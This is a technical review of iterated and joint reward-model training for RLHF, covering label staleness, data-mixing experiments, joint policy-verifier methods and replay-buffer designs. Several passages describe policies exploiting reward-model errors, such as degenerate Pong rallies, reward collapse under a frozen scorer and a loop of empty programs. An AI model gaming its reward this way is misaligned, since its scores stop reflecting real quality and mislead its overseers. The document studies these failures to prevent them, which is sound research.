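Iterated labelling is older than RLHF for chatbots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. While the agent trained against this reward model, people kept making new comparisons, and the reward model learned from all the comparisons so far.

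To test whether the new comparisons mattered, Christiano and colleagues also trained reward models only on comparisons from the beginning of training. These reward models did poorly, even though they were trained on the same number of simulated labels, 700 for each robot task and about 5,500 for each game. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. Christiano and colleagues concluded that these reward models had captured only part of the true reward.

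The experiment probably overstates the danger for language models. An untrained agent moves at random, so its early clips show almost no skilled play. A language model can already write competent answers when reinforcement learning begins, and its first and last responses are much more alike than the agent's early and late clips.

Christiano and colleagues collected more labels early than late. They made the labelling rate inversely proportional to the time $t$ since training began, so the number of labels between times $a$ and $b$ was

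$$\int_a^b \frac{c}{t}\,dt \;=\; c\,\ln\frac{b}{a}$$

Each doubling of training time therefore received the same number of labels, with as many between steps 1,000 and 2,000 as between 2,000 and 4,000. This schedule gave the agent a reasonable scorer at the start and left some labels for behaviour that appeared later.

Five years later, Bai, Jones and colleagues applied the idea to Anthropic's chat models in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They had found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of examples in that range. A policy trained to get high scores should supply such examples. So about once a week, they had crowdworkers compare responses from their best policies, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. Reinforcement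 learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so they deployed several snapshots at once to keep the data diverse.

Bai and colleagues then tested the newer data with the size of the dataset held fixed. They trained one reward model on 44,000 comparisons, mostly of responses from early models. They trained another on about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources: the early models, models that used an early reward model to choose the best of several samples, and the policies from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixture. The labels may not explain all of that preference, because the training prompts came from the comparison data and the two policies were therefore trained on different prompts. The result supports adding newer data, but it doesn't show that a team should discard the old data, since a third of the mixture still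 came from the early models.

As the policy improves, its responses become harder to compare. Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of comparisons from the early models, but only 67% from the weekly rounds. *Llama 2* (2023) reports the same difficulty with Meta's chat model. Over 14 weekly batches and more than a million comparisons, the share of pairs that annotators found nearly equal rose sharply.

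Labels on near-ties are less informative. If annotators pick the better response with probability $p$, a label carries $1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits of information about which response is better. That is 0.53 bits at $p = 0.9$ but only 0.03 at $p = 0.6$. A later round may therefore need many more labels than an early one to provide the scorer with the same amount of information.

New labels can also fail because annotators answer the wrong question. To study harmful behaviour, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and choose the *more* harmful of two responses at every turn. The resulting data contained many examples of what to avoid but, beyond the first turn, hardly any thoughtful answers to harmful requests. Some policies learned to recommend therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues thought more data of the same kind would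 not easily fix this, and planned to ask for the best response instead.

### How long a scorer lasts

The right interval between rounds depends on how quickly a scorer loses accuracy. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) give rare figures from a commercial product, Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained a series of 70-billion-parameter reward models on a growing set of human comparisons and tested each on batches from four dates in 2024. The table shows accuracy on comparisons from existing conversations, where guessing gives 50%.

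| Newest batch in training | Tested on 23 September | 18 October | 18 November | 29 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model did much worse on the next batch than on the batches it was trained on. The September model lost 15 points in less than a month, which suggests that it went out of date very quickly.

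But the September model's accuracy on the December batch was 57.5%, about the same as on the October batch. If the policy's gradual change had caused the earlier drop, accuracy should have kept falling as the policy moved further away. The October model was trained on more data, some of it newer, yet it did slightly worse on the December batch than the September model. Much of the drop probably comes from differences that arise between any two batches, such as in the prompts, the annotators and the models that wrote the responses. The only hint that fresher data helped is the November model's 61.9% on the December batch, and that model was also trained on more data.

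Keeping the old batches in the training data did no visible harm. The December model was as accurate on the September batch as the September model had been, or slightly more accurate. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the labelling guidelines, which hardly changed between batches. They always trained on all the data collected so far, so their results don't show how a model trained only on the newest batch would have done.

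A scorer can also fail within a single round if training pushes the policy too far. On user conversations, the reward model scored responses from the twelfth version of the chat model above the old version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual win rate of 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal test conversations, the win rate was only 43.7%. A measure of how deeply real users engaged with the characters then fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. Such a limit seems more useful than a fixed schedule because it responds to how hard the policy has optimised against the scorer.

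*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) appears to provide evidence that a frozen verifier can stay useful for a whole round. Wu and Raghunathan trained a verifier to write feedback on a policy's attempts at hard maths problems. A copy of the same model was given the correct solution, which makes mistakes easier to find, and the verifier learned to match that copy's feedback without seeing the solution. They then froze the verifier and trained the policy for one round, in which the policy wrote a solution, read the verifier's feedback and tried again.

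The policy had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. After the round with the verifier, the share of correct first attempts rose from 23.7% to 31.2%, without the verifier at test time. When the policy could revise its answers up to 20 times with feedback, the share of correct answers rose from 30.4% to 43.3%.

However, the reward came from comparing the final answer with an answer key, not from the verifier, so the policy couldn't raise its reward by exploiting the verifier's errors. Most of the improvement also didn't depend on a trained verifier. When the policy gave itself feedback, first attempts still reached 29.8%, which is 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained, and revised answers reached 39.4%. The experiment shows that a frozen verifier can keep giving useful feedback for one round. A scorer whose outputs serve as the reward may become unreliable sooner, because training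 pushes the policy much harder to exploit its errors.

### Newest labels, all labels or a sample

After several rounds, a team has to decide what to do with the old labels. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared three options directly:

- Train the scorer only on the newest round.
- Train it on every round so far.
- Draw a sample from every round, keeping the total the same size as one round.

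Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 410M, a small open language model, on example responses to get the starting policy. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model picked the better response in each pair. They then trained a new reward model, with 70 million parameters in the main experiments and 160 million in others, and trained the policy against this reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. In the main comparison, they reset the policy to its starting weights at the beginning of each round.

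| Scorer's training data in round four | Number of pairs | Share from earlier rounds | Random seeds | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest round only | 1,000 | None | 4 | Lowest, by a little |
| Sample of all rounds | 1,000 | About 75% | 8 | Slightly higher |
| All rounds | 4,000 | 75% | 8 | Highest |

All three options did much better than a single round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence under all three options. Training on all rounds led most clearly at divergences between 50 and 200. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

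Wolf and colleagues also tried to keep the information from old rounds without retraining on the old pairs. They averaged the scores of all the reward models so far, or averaged the models' weights. With 70-million-parameter models, neither method did clearly better than using the newest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score each came close to training on all the data. Old reward models may be worth keeping if they are large enough, although training the policy then requires running several of them on every response.

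Wolf and colleagues rescaled the scores from each reward model and from the gold model to the same mean and spread, then measured how far apart the two distributions were. In the fourth round, the distance stayed low throughout for the reward model trained only on the newest pairs. This is weak evidence that fresh data made the reward model more accurate, because two models can produce the same distribution of scores and disagree completely about which responses deserve the high ones.

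### Does the age of the labels explain the result?

The scorer trained on all the data did best, but this is weak evidence about how the age of the data matters. By the fourth round, that scorer had four times as many examples as the others, and 1,000 comparisons is a tiny dataset. Gao and colleagues had already shown that more comparisons reduce overoptimisation. A team with a million comparisons might gain much less from keeping the old ones.

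The constant-size sample is the better test of whether old labels are harmful, because it replaces about three quarters of the newest pairs with older ones and leaves the total unchanged. It did slightly better than the newest round alone, whereas harmful labels should have made it do worse. The difference was small, and Wolf and colleagues ran only four seeds with the newest data, so the safest reading is that replacing the pairs made little difference.

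Even this comparison doesn't test stale data properly, because the policy returned to its starting weights each round. At the start of the fourth round, it was the same model that had generated the first round's pairs, so those pairs matched its outputs exactly. The newest pairs came from the policy at the end of the third round, after 6,000 training steps. The scorer trained only on the newest pairs therefore had to score early responses unlike any in its training data, while the sample included responses from both the start of training and near its end.

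If the policy is never restarted, it might not write anything like its first responses again. An experiment would isolate the effect of the data's age by continuing the policy from where it stopped and comparing a scorer trained on the newest pairs with one trained on a sample of the same size from all rounds. Wolf and colleagues did let some policies continue, but they trained the scorers for those policies on samples from all rounds, and they compared the three ways of combining data only with restarts.

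The continuing policies overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and their average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. The same kind of sampled data worked well when the policy restarted, so old labels alone can't explain the failure. Wolf and colleagues blame a loss of variety in the policy's answers after so much optimisation. A policy that gives nearly the same answer every time leaves a better scorer few alternatives to reward. Fresher labels might still have helped a little.

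Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise, starting each round from weights between those the previous round started and ended with. These policies improved steadily on average, especially with the larger reward model, but the runs that had overoptimised most still didn't recover. A team that continues from its latest policy therefore needs to stop each round early, before the policy overoptimises. Restarting is safer but loses whatever the policy had learned, except what it can relearn from the new scorer.

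*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between improving the policy and refitting the reward model. Here too, the policy did best with a mixture of old and new machine-labeled pairs. The older pairs were labeled by the original reward model, and the newer pairs' labels were based on changes in the policy's outputs. Using the newer pairs alone did only moderate harm to the policy and made the reward model slightly less accurate. The two kinds of pairs differed in how they were labeled as well as in age, so the benefit may have come from combining two sources of information.

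### Do the rounds settle down?

In principle, retraining could continue forever without reaching a stable scorer. Let $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ be the distribution of prompts and responses that results from training a policy against a scorer with parameters $\phi$. Wolf and colleagues point out that a scorer is stable under retraining if

$$\phi_S \;=\; \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}(\phi_S)}\big[\ell(x,y;\phi)\big]$$

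A stable scorer is already the best fit to the responses it causes the policy to write, so another round would return the same scorer.

This can fail with the earlier reward model, whose score is a linear function of summary length. If it is trained on short summaries, the policy learns to write long ones. If it is then trained only on those long summaries, the policy returns to short ones and the cycle repeats. Training it on both rounds would roughly cancel the two slopes and reduce the swings, but a linear score still couldn't represent the readers' preference for about 100 words.

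A theorem that Wolf and colleagues cite guarantees steady convergence under three conditions. Two concern the shape of the loss function, and the third is that a small change in the scorer causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning generally breaks the third condition, because a slight change in the rewards can lead to a very different policy. Results in their experiments still improved from round to round and didn't cycle, even when they trained on only the newest data. However, real reward models are more flexible than a linear model, and four rounds may be too few for a slow cycle to show.

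### The cost of another round

Labels were cheap in the Atari experiments. Contractors needed 3 to 5 seconds to compare each pair of clips. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computation for one run cost about $25. Comparing two long answers takes much longer, and checking a proof or a program takes longer still.

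According to Lambert, a team has to book annotators for maths or programming weeks in advance, so it can't easily postpone a collection until a better checkpoint is ready. Teams spend part of the first weeks of a contract refining the instructions, and they expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones. Data that a team can't feed straight into its training system often becomes stale before anyone uses it.

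The delay matters most if the policy keeps training. If a policy makes 200 updates a day and labels take a week to arrive, even the newest labels are already 1,400 updates old when they arrive. Pausing the policy avoids this but leaves expensive hardware idle. Uneven delivery also causes problems. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, one simulated robot made irregular progress because a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule.

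Keeping all the old labels takes more computation but no extra labelling. In Wolf and colleagues' comparison, each option used 4,000 labels over four rounds, and dropping old labels saved computation only in fitting the scorer. If every round adds one batch and the scorer trains on all of them, $n$ rounds process $n(n+1)/2$ batches. That is 10 batches after four rounds and 105 after fourteen, compared with 4 and 14 if old labels are dropped. This growth may be tolerable for a while, since fitting the reward model took only a quarter as long as a block of policy training in Ackermann and colleagues' timed run. Restarting the policy takes more computation. Four rounds took Wolf and colleagues about 35 hours on one high-end GPU, with a policy of less than half a billion parameters.

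Many teams avoid the cost of human labels by using a model as the judge. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue that repeated human labelling is usually infeasible for open-source projects. They train a preference model on a range of public datasets and use it instead of human labellers. Each round then needs only computation, and new labels can arrive within hours.

This makes the responses fresh, but the preference model that labels them is still frozen and was trained on other models' responses. A reward model fitted to its labels will learn its mistakes. Wolf and colleagues' experiments can't measure this risk, because the same gold reward model labelled the responses and measured the policy's true quality. If it had overrated some kind of response, the labels and the final scores would have contained the same error.

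## Training the verifier on the policy's current outputs

When a team collects labels in rounds, the scorer's newest training examples can be a full round old. Joint training reduces their age to a few updates at most, because the trainer continually updates the scorer on responses the policy has just written. If the task has an answer key, labeling adds almost no work, since the trainer already compares every response with the key to compute the policy's reward.

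A team with an answer key could use it as the reward instead of a learned verifier, so training the verifier jointly with the policy is only worthwhile if the verifier is useful for something the key isn't. It may rate individual steps, recognise right answers in unusual formats, or pick the best of several answers after training.

### Rating the steps of an answer

An answer key labels whole solutions, not their steps. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, present PRIME, a method that derives step rewards from whole-answer labels. It relies on a kind of scorer that *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced, which is itself a language model $\pi_\phi$. Its score for a response is

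$$r_\phi(y) \;=\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \;=\; \sum_t \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the starting policy. Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ so that $\sigma(r_\phi(y))$ predicts whether the response is correct, and each term of the sum is then used as the reward for one token. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value in the experiments, a token gets a reward of about 0.035 if it is twice as likely under $\pi_\phi$ as under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

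One step of PRIME goes like this:

1. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 prompts.
2. A rule-based checker compares each maths answer with the key, or computes the share of unit tests that a program passes.
3. The trainer drops prompts that the policy finds too easy or too hard.
4. The scorer computes token rewards for the remaining responses.
5. The trainer updates the scorer on the same responses, using the checker's labels.
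6. The trainer updates the policy on the token rewards and the checker's rewards together.

In this order, the scorer rates each response before being trained on its correctness label, so the newest examples it has trained on are one step old. Elsewhere in the paper, Cui and colleagues describe the scorer's update as coming first. The newest examples would then come from the current step, but the scorer would be rating responses whose labels it had just been trained on. The order probably makes little difference, because a single update changes the scorer very little.

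Starting from a 7-billion-parameter maths model, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven maths and programming benchmarks after 240 steps, compared with 36.9% for training on the checker's reward alone. It reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps and, although updating the scorer made each step 28% longer, in about half the total time.

Those gains might come from using token rewards at all, regardless of how recent the scorer's data is. Cui and colleagues therefore first trained a scorer on 500,000 examples from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, then froze it in one run and kept updating it on the policy's responses in another. They measured how accurately it told the policy's right responses from its wrong ones. The frozen scorer's accuracy started high and gradually fell, while the updated scorer's accuracy rose. The policy also improved more with the updated scorer. This is good evidence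 that a frozen scorer can become outdated within a couple of hundred steps. But the updated scorer also received more training, which may explain part of its advantage.

A third scorer began as a copy of the policy's starting model. Since $\pi_\phi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ were identical at first, it gave every token a reward of zero. The policy did best with this scorer, and much better than with the one trained on 500,000 extra examples. Cui and colleagues suggest that training a scorer only on the policy's own responses reduces distribution shift. Starting with zero rewards may also help, since a pretrained scorer's errors affect the policy from the first update.

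*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training fits the score of a whole response, while the policy's rewards come from parts of it. If a correct solution should score 2, its loss is the same whether the credit goes to the crucial step or to the closing sentence. Fresh responses don't fix this weakness. PRIME also needs a right-or-wrong label for every response. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) avoids the need for these labels by learning from pairs of attempts, one better than the other, and it uses the latest snapshot of the policy as the reference model.

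*RL Tango* (Zha, Gao and colleagues, 2025) alternates between training the policy and training the verifier, updating the policy three times, then the verifier once. The verifier writes out its reasoning, judges each step of a solution correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the whole. In a five-step solution, the policy gains 0.2 for each step the verifier accepts and loses 0.2 for each one it rejects, on top of its reward from the answer key. The verifier also learns by reinforcement learning, receiving one point when its final verdict agrees with the key and up to 0.8 points for following the required format. Nothing checks its verdicts on individual steps, so they improve only if learning to reach the right final verdict also makes the verifier better at judging steps.

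With this verifier, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 46.1% on five maths benchmarks after 200 updates, compared with 37.0% for GRPO using the answer key alone. The policy matched GRPO's final accuracy after 60 updates, but by then the verifier had also received about 60 updates, including 40 before the policy started, and it had to write a judgement of every solution. Tango also beat PRIME with the same data and starting model, but both methods use fresh responses, so this comparison tests the kind of verifier.

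Zha and colleagues tested a frozen verifier on a toy task, joining the last letters of a list of words, in which a program can check every step. The policy trained with it made no progress for about 20 steps and finished below a policy trained without any verifier. The frozen verifier was inaccurate from the start, and its F1 scores changed only slightly as the policy changed, so the poor result came from the verifier's initial inaccuracy rather than from its becoming outdated. In another run, they froze the policy and trained the verifier until its accuracy levelled off. Training a new policy against that verifier would have tested for staleness, but the published comparison doesn't include such a run.

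### Widening a strict answer checker

A rule-based checker can be precise and still miss many right answers. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, tried a common checker on 1,098 responses to maths problems. Of the 360 responses it accepted, 96% were right, but it also rejected 204 of the 549 right ones. They wanted a reward that recognises such answers and is still hard to exploit, so they trained a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters that reads the question, the reference answer and the response. Each training step has four parts:

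1. The policy writes 16 responses to each question, the reward model scores them, and the trainer updates the policy.
2. The trainer picks a response at random from those that the rule-based checker accepts.
3. An assistant model rewrites this response to end in a wrong answer, and tries again if the checker accepts the result.
4. The trainer updates the reward model to score the original above the rewrite.

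The third part is needed because the checker can't reliably identify the policy's own wrong answers. In the test, 28% of the responses it rejected were correct, so using rejected responses as wrong examples would teach the reward model to be as strict as the checker. The drawback is that only the correct response in each pair is on-policy, so the reward model never trains on the policy's own mistakes, including any it currently rewards.

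Hong and colleagues compared this method with using the checker as the reward and with using the same reward model without updating it. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Updated reward model (Cooper) | 58.0% | 42.7% |

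The paper reports 38.9% for Qwen with the frozen reward model, but the five benchmark scores average 29.2%. By either figure, the policy ended up far worse than it started. Accuracy collapsed after about 120 steps as the reward rose to nearly 1, a clear case of overoptimisation. Updating the reward model prevented this.

It is less clear that fresh data prevented it, because the updates never trained the reward model on what the policy was exploiting. Perhaps any steady change to a reward model makes its errors harder to exploit, which may also be why refitting helped in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments. A useful control would update the reward model just as often but on pairs built from the starting policy's responses.

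Hong and colleagues also found that the updated reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed within half a point of 89.7%, which shows that the updates did no harm. This result can't show that the updates helped, because the policy exploited the frozen reward model even though that model scored 89.4% on the same benchmark.

Cooper beat the rule-based checker by only about 0.5 points on each model, and it still needs the checker and the answer key. It might be more useful for tasks where a rule can confirm some right answers but misses most of them.

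### One model that solves and judges

A single model can learn to write answers and to judge them. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, do this for programming. The model writes four programs for each problem, and unit tests show which ones work. The trainer then pairs up these same programs, and the model scores both programs in each pair from 1 to 10. Let $v$ be a score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $y$ be 1 for a working program and 0 for a faulty one. The reward for judging programs $A$ and $B$ is

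$$r_{\mathrm{verif}} \;=\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\in\{A,B\}} \mathbb{1}\big(|v_i-y_i|\le 0.2\big)\,\big(1-|v_i-y_i|\big)$$

A score therefore earns a reward only if it is within 0.2 of the true value. The trainer updates the model on both this objective and the usual one for writing programs.

The reward for writing a program comes from the unit tests alone, so the verifier's mistakes can't raise it. V1 therefore can't show whether fresh data prevent overoptimisation. The verifier matters after training, when the model writes 16 programs and compares them in pairs to choose one. On one benchmark, the chosen program worked 53.9% of the time, compared with 47.4% for a version trained to score one program at a time. In the examples that Singh and colleagues examined from a model without this training, individual scores often failed to separate the candidates. For one problem, 12 of 16 programs got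 full marks, although only four worked.

Singh and colleagues allowed every method eight outputs per problem. The ordinary baseline used all eight for programs, while V1 used four for programs and four for judgements. V1's first attempts still succeeded more often than the baseline's, by 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 percentage points on three benchmarks. First attempts involve no selection among programs, so learning to judge programs apparently also made the model better at writing them. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (Sareen, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar improvement in maths after training a model both to solve problems and to answer yes or no when asked whether a solution is correct.

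When one model learns both to answer problems and to verify answers, the benefit of learning two tasks is easy to mistake for that of fresh verifier data. Sareen and colleagues compared their model with one that had no verification training, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. PRIME, Tango and Cooper avoid this problem because their scorers are separate models. A fair test with a shared model has to train two versions on both tasks and change only the source of the answers they judge.

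Singh and colleagues compared two versions of a model that learned to judge programs. One judged programs the starting model had written before training, eight for each problem, while the other judged the programs it was currently writing. The second version did better on all three benchmarks after only 150 steps. This is the most direct evidence that training a verifier on current outputs helps, because both versions kept training as verifiers.

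A benchmark score depends on both the programs the model writes and how well it chooses among them, and the fresh data could have improved either. Having both versions judge the same set of programs would separate the two effects.

### When no answer key exists

Without an answer key, the policy's new responses have no labels. A PRIME training step takes about 11 minutes, and human labellers could hardly judge a thousand long answers in that time. A model therefore has to label them, often the policy or the verifier being trained.

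Without an answer key, the trainer can have the policy answer each question many times and treat the most common answer as right. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can lead to a "consensus trap". Voting rewards agreement, so the policy's answers become more alike, and an error that wins the vote becomes more common with every update.

At first, voting assigns mostly correct rewards even when the winning answer is wrong. Suppose an error wins with 10 votes out of 32 and the other 22 answers are also wrong. The trainer is right to give those 22 no reward, so 69% of the rewards are correct. Once 30 of the 32 responses agree on the error, only 6% of the rewards are correct. In Pan and colleagues' run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%, while the winning answer was right for about 70% of questions throughout.

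Discarding questions with little agreement among the policy's answers helped only briefly, because its answers soon agreed on nearly every question. Pan and colleagues instead use the same model as a verifier. It judges up to eight of the solutions that reached the most common answer, and the trainer drops the question unless more than half of them pass. On the remaining questions, the verifier learns to accept solutions with the most common answer and to reject one with the rarest answer. The model also trains on correcting solutions that the verifier rejected.

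The verifier's labels contain the vote's errors, but the vote is right often enough for the verifier to learn from it. The share of wrong answers it rejected (its true negative rate) rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, and it rejected only about 5% of right answers. If 75 of 100 winning answers are right, a verifier with these rates keeps about 71 right answers and 13 wrong ones, so about 85% of the labels it keeps are correct. In the actual run, label accuracy rose from 75% to 88%. The verifier still accepted about half of the wrong answers, and it then learned to accept them more readily.

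Pan and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows how often first attempts were right, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Training method | First attempts right |
|---|---|
| Voting alone | 33.1% |
| Verifier frozen | 33.4% |
| Verifier trained, but not used to drop questions | 34.6% |
| Full method | 36.9% |

The third row suggests that part of the gain came from learning several tasks, although CoVerRL's training settings also differed from the voting baseline's. The remaining 2.3 points came from using the verifier to clean up the labels. The frozen verifier, like Tango's, had no verification training, so this experiment doesn't show whether training it on old responses would have been enough.

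Voting doesn't work for open-ended writing, where no two answers match. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead use the reward model itself to label the policy's responses. They give the reward model a second output, which predicts the average reward for a prompt. A response counts as good if it scores above this prediction and bad if it scores below. Early in training, they ignore responses that score close to the prediction. They update the reward model to raise the scores of good responses and lower those of bad ones, then train the policy with it.

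This loop uses no outside judgement, so if the reward model overrates a response, the update can raise that response's score further. The reward model still improved slightly on six standard benchmarks when Wang and colleagues trained it alongside a 4-billion-parameter policy.

| Reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before joint training | 76.0% |
| More training on existing preference data | 76.4% |
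| Self-labelled responses, policy frozen | 76.5% |
| Self-labelled responses, policy updated | 77.3% |
| As above, with the group's actual average in place of the prediction | 68.6% |

The third and fourth rows differ only in whether the policy kept changing, so their 0.8-point gap estimates how much newer responses add. This estimate is shaky because a single benchmark accounts for about two thirds of the gap. With another reinforcement learning algorithm, the version with an updated policy also scored 76.5%, and with a 3-billion-parameter policy, the gap was only 0.3 points. In the last row, the score fell by almost 9 points even though the predicted average and the actual one should be nearly the same, so self-labelling must be fragile.

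Wang and colleagues give a proof that improving the policy also produces harder examples for the reward model. But they assume that the policy's updates increase the reward model's errors, which is close to what they set out to explain.

Another of their results suggests that the reward model doesn't have to stay matched to the policy. They froze the final reward model and used it to train a new policy, whose answers won 54.2% of comparisons with GPT-5.2's, after an adjustment for length. The policy trained alongside the changing reward model won 53.3%, and one trained against the original reward model, also frozen, won 51.7%. The new policy did best even though it had written none of the final reward model's training examples, so joint training seems to have helped mainly by producing a better reward model.

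In the same comparison, PRIME lowered the win rate on these open-ended tasks from 50.0% to 43.4%, which shows how much it depends on its answer key.

### How joint training fails

A scorer that keeps learning can collapse in ways that a frozen one can't. At the start of Tango's training, most of the policy's solutions were wrong, and the verifier quickly learned to reject everything. To counter this, Zha and colleagues weighted correct and incorrect solutions in inverse proportion to the square root of their frequency. If 10 solutions are right and 90 are wrong, each right one counts three times as much as each wrong one. In one of Pan and colleagues' comparisons, a verifier trained on majority votes collapsed in the same way, and the policy's accuracy collapsed with it. CoVerRL prevents this by using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. PRIME removes very easy and very hard prompts,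 which also helps balance the scorer's data. Late in training, wrong answers may become scarce instead, and the scorer may lose its ability to detect errors that the policy has stopped making.

Without the 0.2 threshold, V1's verifier learned to give every program a middling score. A score of 0.5 always earns half a point, which is also the average for a blind guess of 0 or 1, so a verifier that can't yet tell the programs apart gains nothing on average by scoring closer to 0 or 1. With the threshold, a middling score earns nothing. With or without the threshold, if a program has a 70% chance of working, the score with the highest expected reward is 1, so V1's scores shouldn't be read as probabilities.

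Singh and colleagues also describe a loop in which the policy writes empty programs. The verifier easily recognises these as wrong and gets full reward. The policy gets no reward for an empty program, but if all four programs for a problem fail, they all get the same reward, so the update for writing programs neither reinforces nor discourages them. Only the reward for judging the programs then changes the shared model on that problem. Fresh data make this loop possible because the verifier trains on whatever the policy currently writes, whereas a stored set of earlier programs would contain few empty ones.

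V1 addresses this by training the verifier only on pairs with at least one working program, which limits what the verifier learns from hard problems. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, only 34% of groups of four programs contain a working one. The verifier also never trains on pairs in which both programs are wrong, though many such pairs will come up when it chooses among answers to hard problems.

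The scorer and the policy can also learn at different speeds. An untrained verifier gives the policy misleading rewards, so Tango trains its verifier for 40 updates before the policy starts. It also gradually reduces the weight on the verifier's step rewards from 0.1 to 0.001, so the policy gains less reward from exploiting them later. A verifier that gets ahead of its policy runs out of new mistakes to learn from and stops improving, as happened when Zha and colleagues froze the policy. Tango updates the policy three times for each verifier update because the policy learns more slowly. PRIME instead updates the scorer each time it collects new responses, at twice the policy's learning rate. The two systems differ in too many other ways to show which balance is better. Some teams accept a small lag and train the scorer on the previous phase's answers.

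A changing scorer also makes rewards hard to interpret. If the policy's answers improve while the scorer becomes stricter, the average reward may not change. Under Cooper, the average reward stayed around 0.5 while test accuracy rose. Cooper's updates depend only on the difference between two scores, so all the scores could drift up or down together without affecting the loss.

To see real progress, a team needs a measure that doesn't change during training. Cui and colleagues track the rule-based checker's reward, and Hong and colleagues test the policy on a fixed set of maths problems. Without an answer key, such a measure may not exist. Pan and colleagues discovered the fall in correct rewards only because they could check against an answer key they had kept out of training. A team without a key would have seen only that the policy increasingly agreed with itself.

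## How buffers of past generations are built

A scorer trained only on the policy's newest responses can lose the ability to detect mistakes that the policy has stopped making, and may reward them if they return. To guard against this, several joint training systems keep a buffer of past generations and draw some or all of the scorer's training examples from it.

Each entry holds a prompt, a response, a label and ideally the training step at which the response was generated. It doesn't need the response's old score, because the scorer will score the response again. Cai and colleagues, whose discriminator compares an expert's answer with the policy's, use their buffer only to supply pairs of answers. They never reuse the discriminator's old outputs or the policy's old probabilities. A buffer used to train the policy would normally need those probabilities to correct for how the policy has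 changed since generating each response.

### Five designs

The designs differ in which entries the trainer deletes and which it draws. All draws below are uniformly random.

```
PREVIOUS PHASE ONLY
  insert(e):     add e to next_store
  end of phase:  store = next_store; empty next_store
  sample(k):     draw k entries from store

SLIDING BUFFER with N places
  insert(e):     add e; if there are now more than N entries,
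                 delete the oldest
  sample(k):     draw k entries

RESERVOIR BUFFER with N places
  insert(e):     count = count + 1
                 if there are fewer than N entries: add e
                 else: j = random whole number from 1 to count
                       if j <= N: replace entry j with e
  sample(k):     draw k entries

KEEP EVERYTHING
  insert(e):     add e
  sample(k):     draw k entries

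EVEN MIXTURE
  insert(e):     insert e into a sliding buffer and a reservoir
  sample(k):     draw k/2 entries from each
```

Keeping only the previous phase's generations suits training that alternates between long stretches of policy training and scorer training. The DynamicRubric evaluator, for example, learns from the previous round's policy. A sliding buffer suits a scorer that learns at every step, because the buffer's contents change gradually.

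The reservoir's replacement rule gives every example generated so far the same chance of being in the store. Suppose that after $n$ examples this chance is $N/n$ for each. The next example enters with probability $N/(n+1)$ and, if it enters, takes the place of a random entry. An existing entry therefore survives with probability $n/(n+1)$, and its overall chance of being in the store becomes

$$\frac{N}{n}\cdot\frac{n}{n+1} \;=\; \frac{N}{n+1}$$

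which is the same as the newcomer's. With 1,000 places, the 2,000th example has a 50% chance of entering and the 100,000th has a 1% chance.

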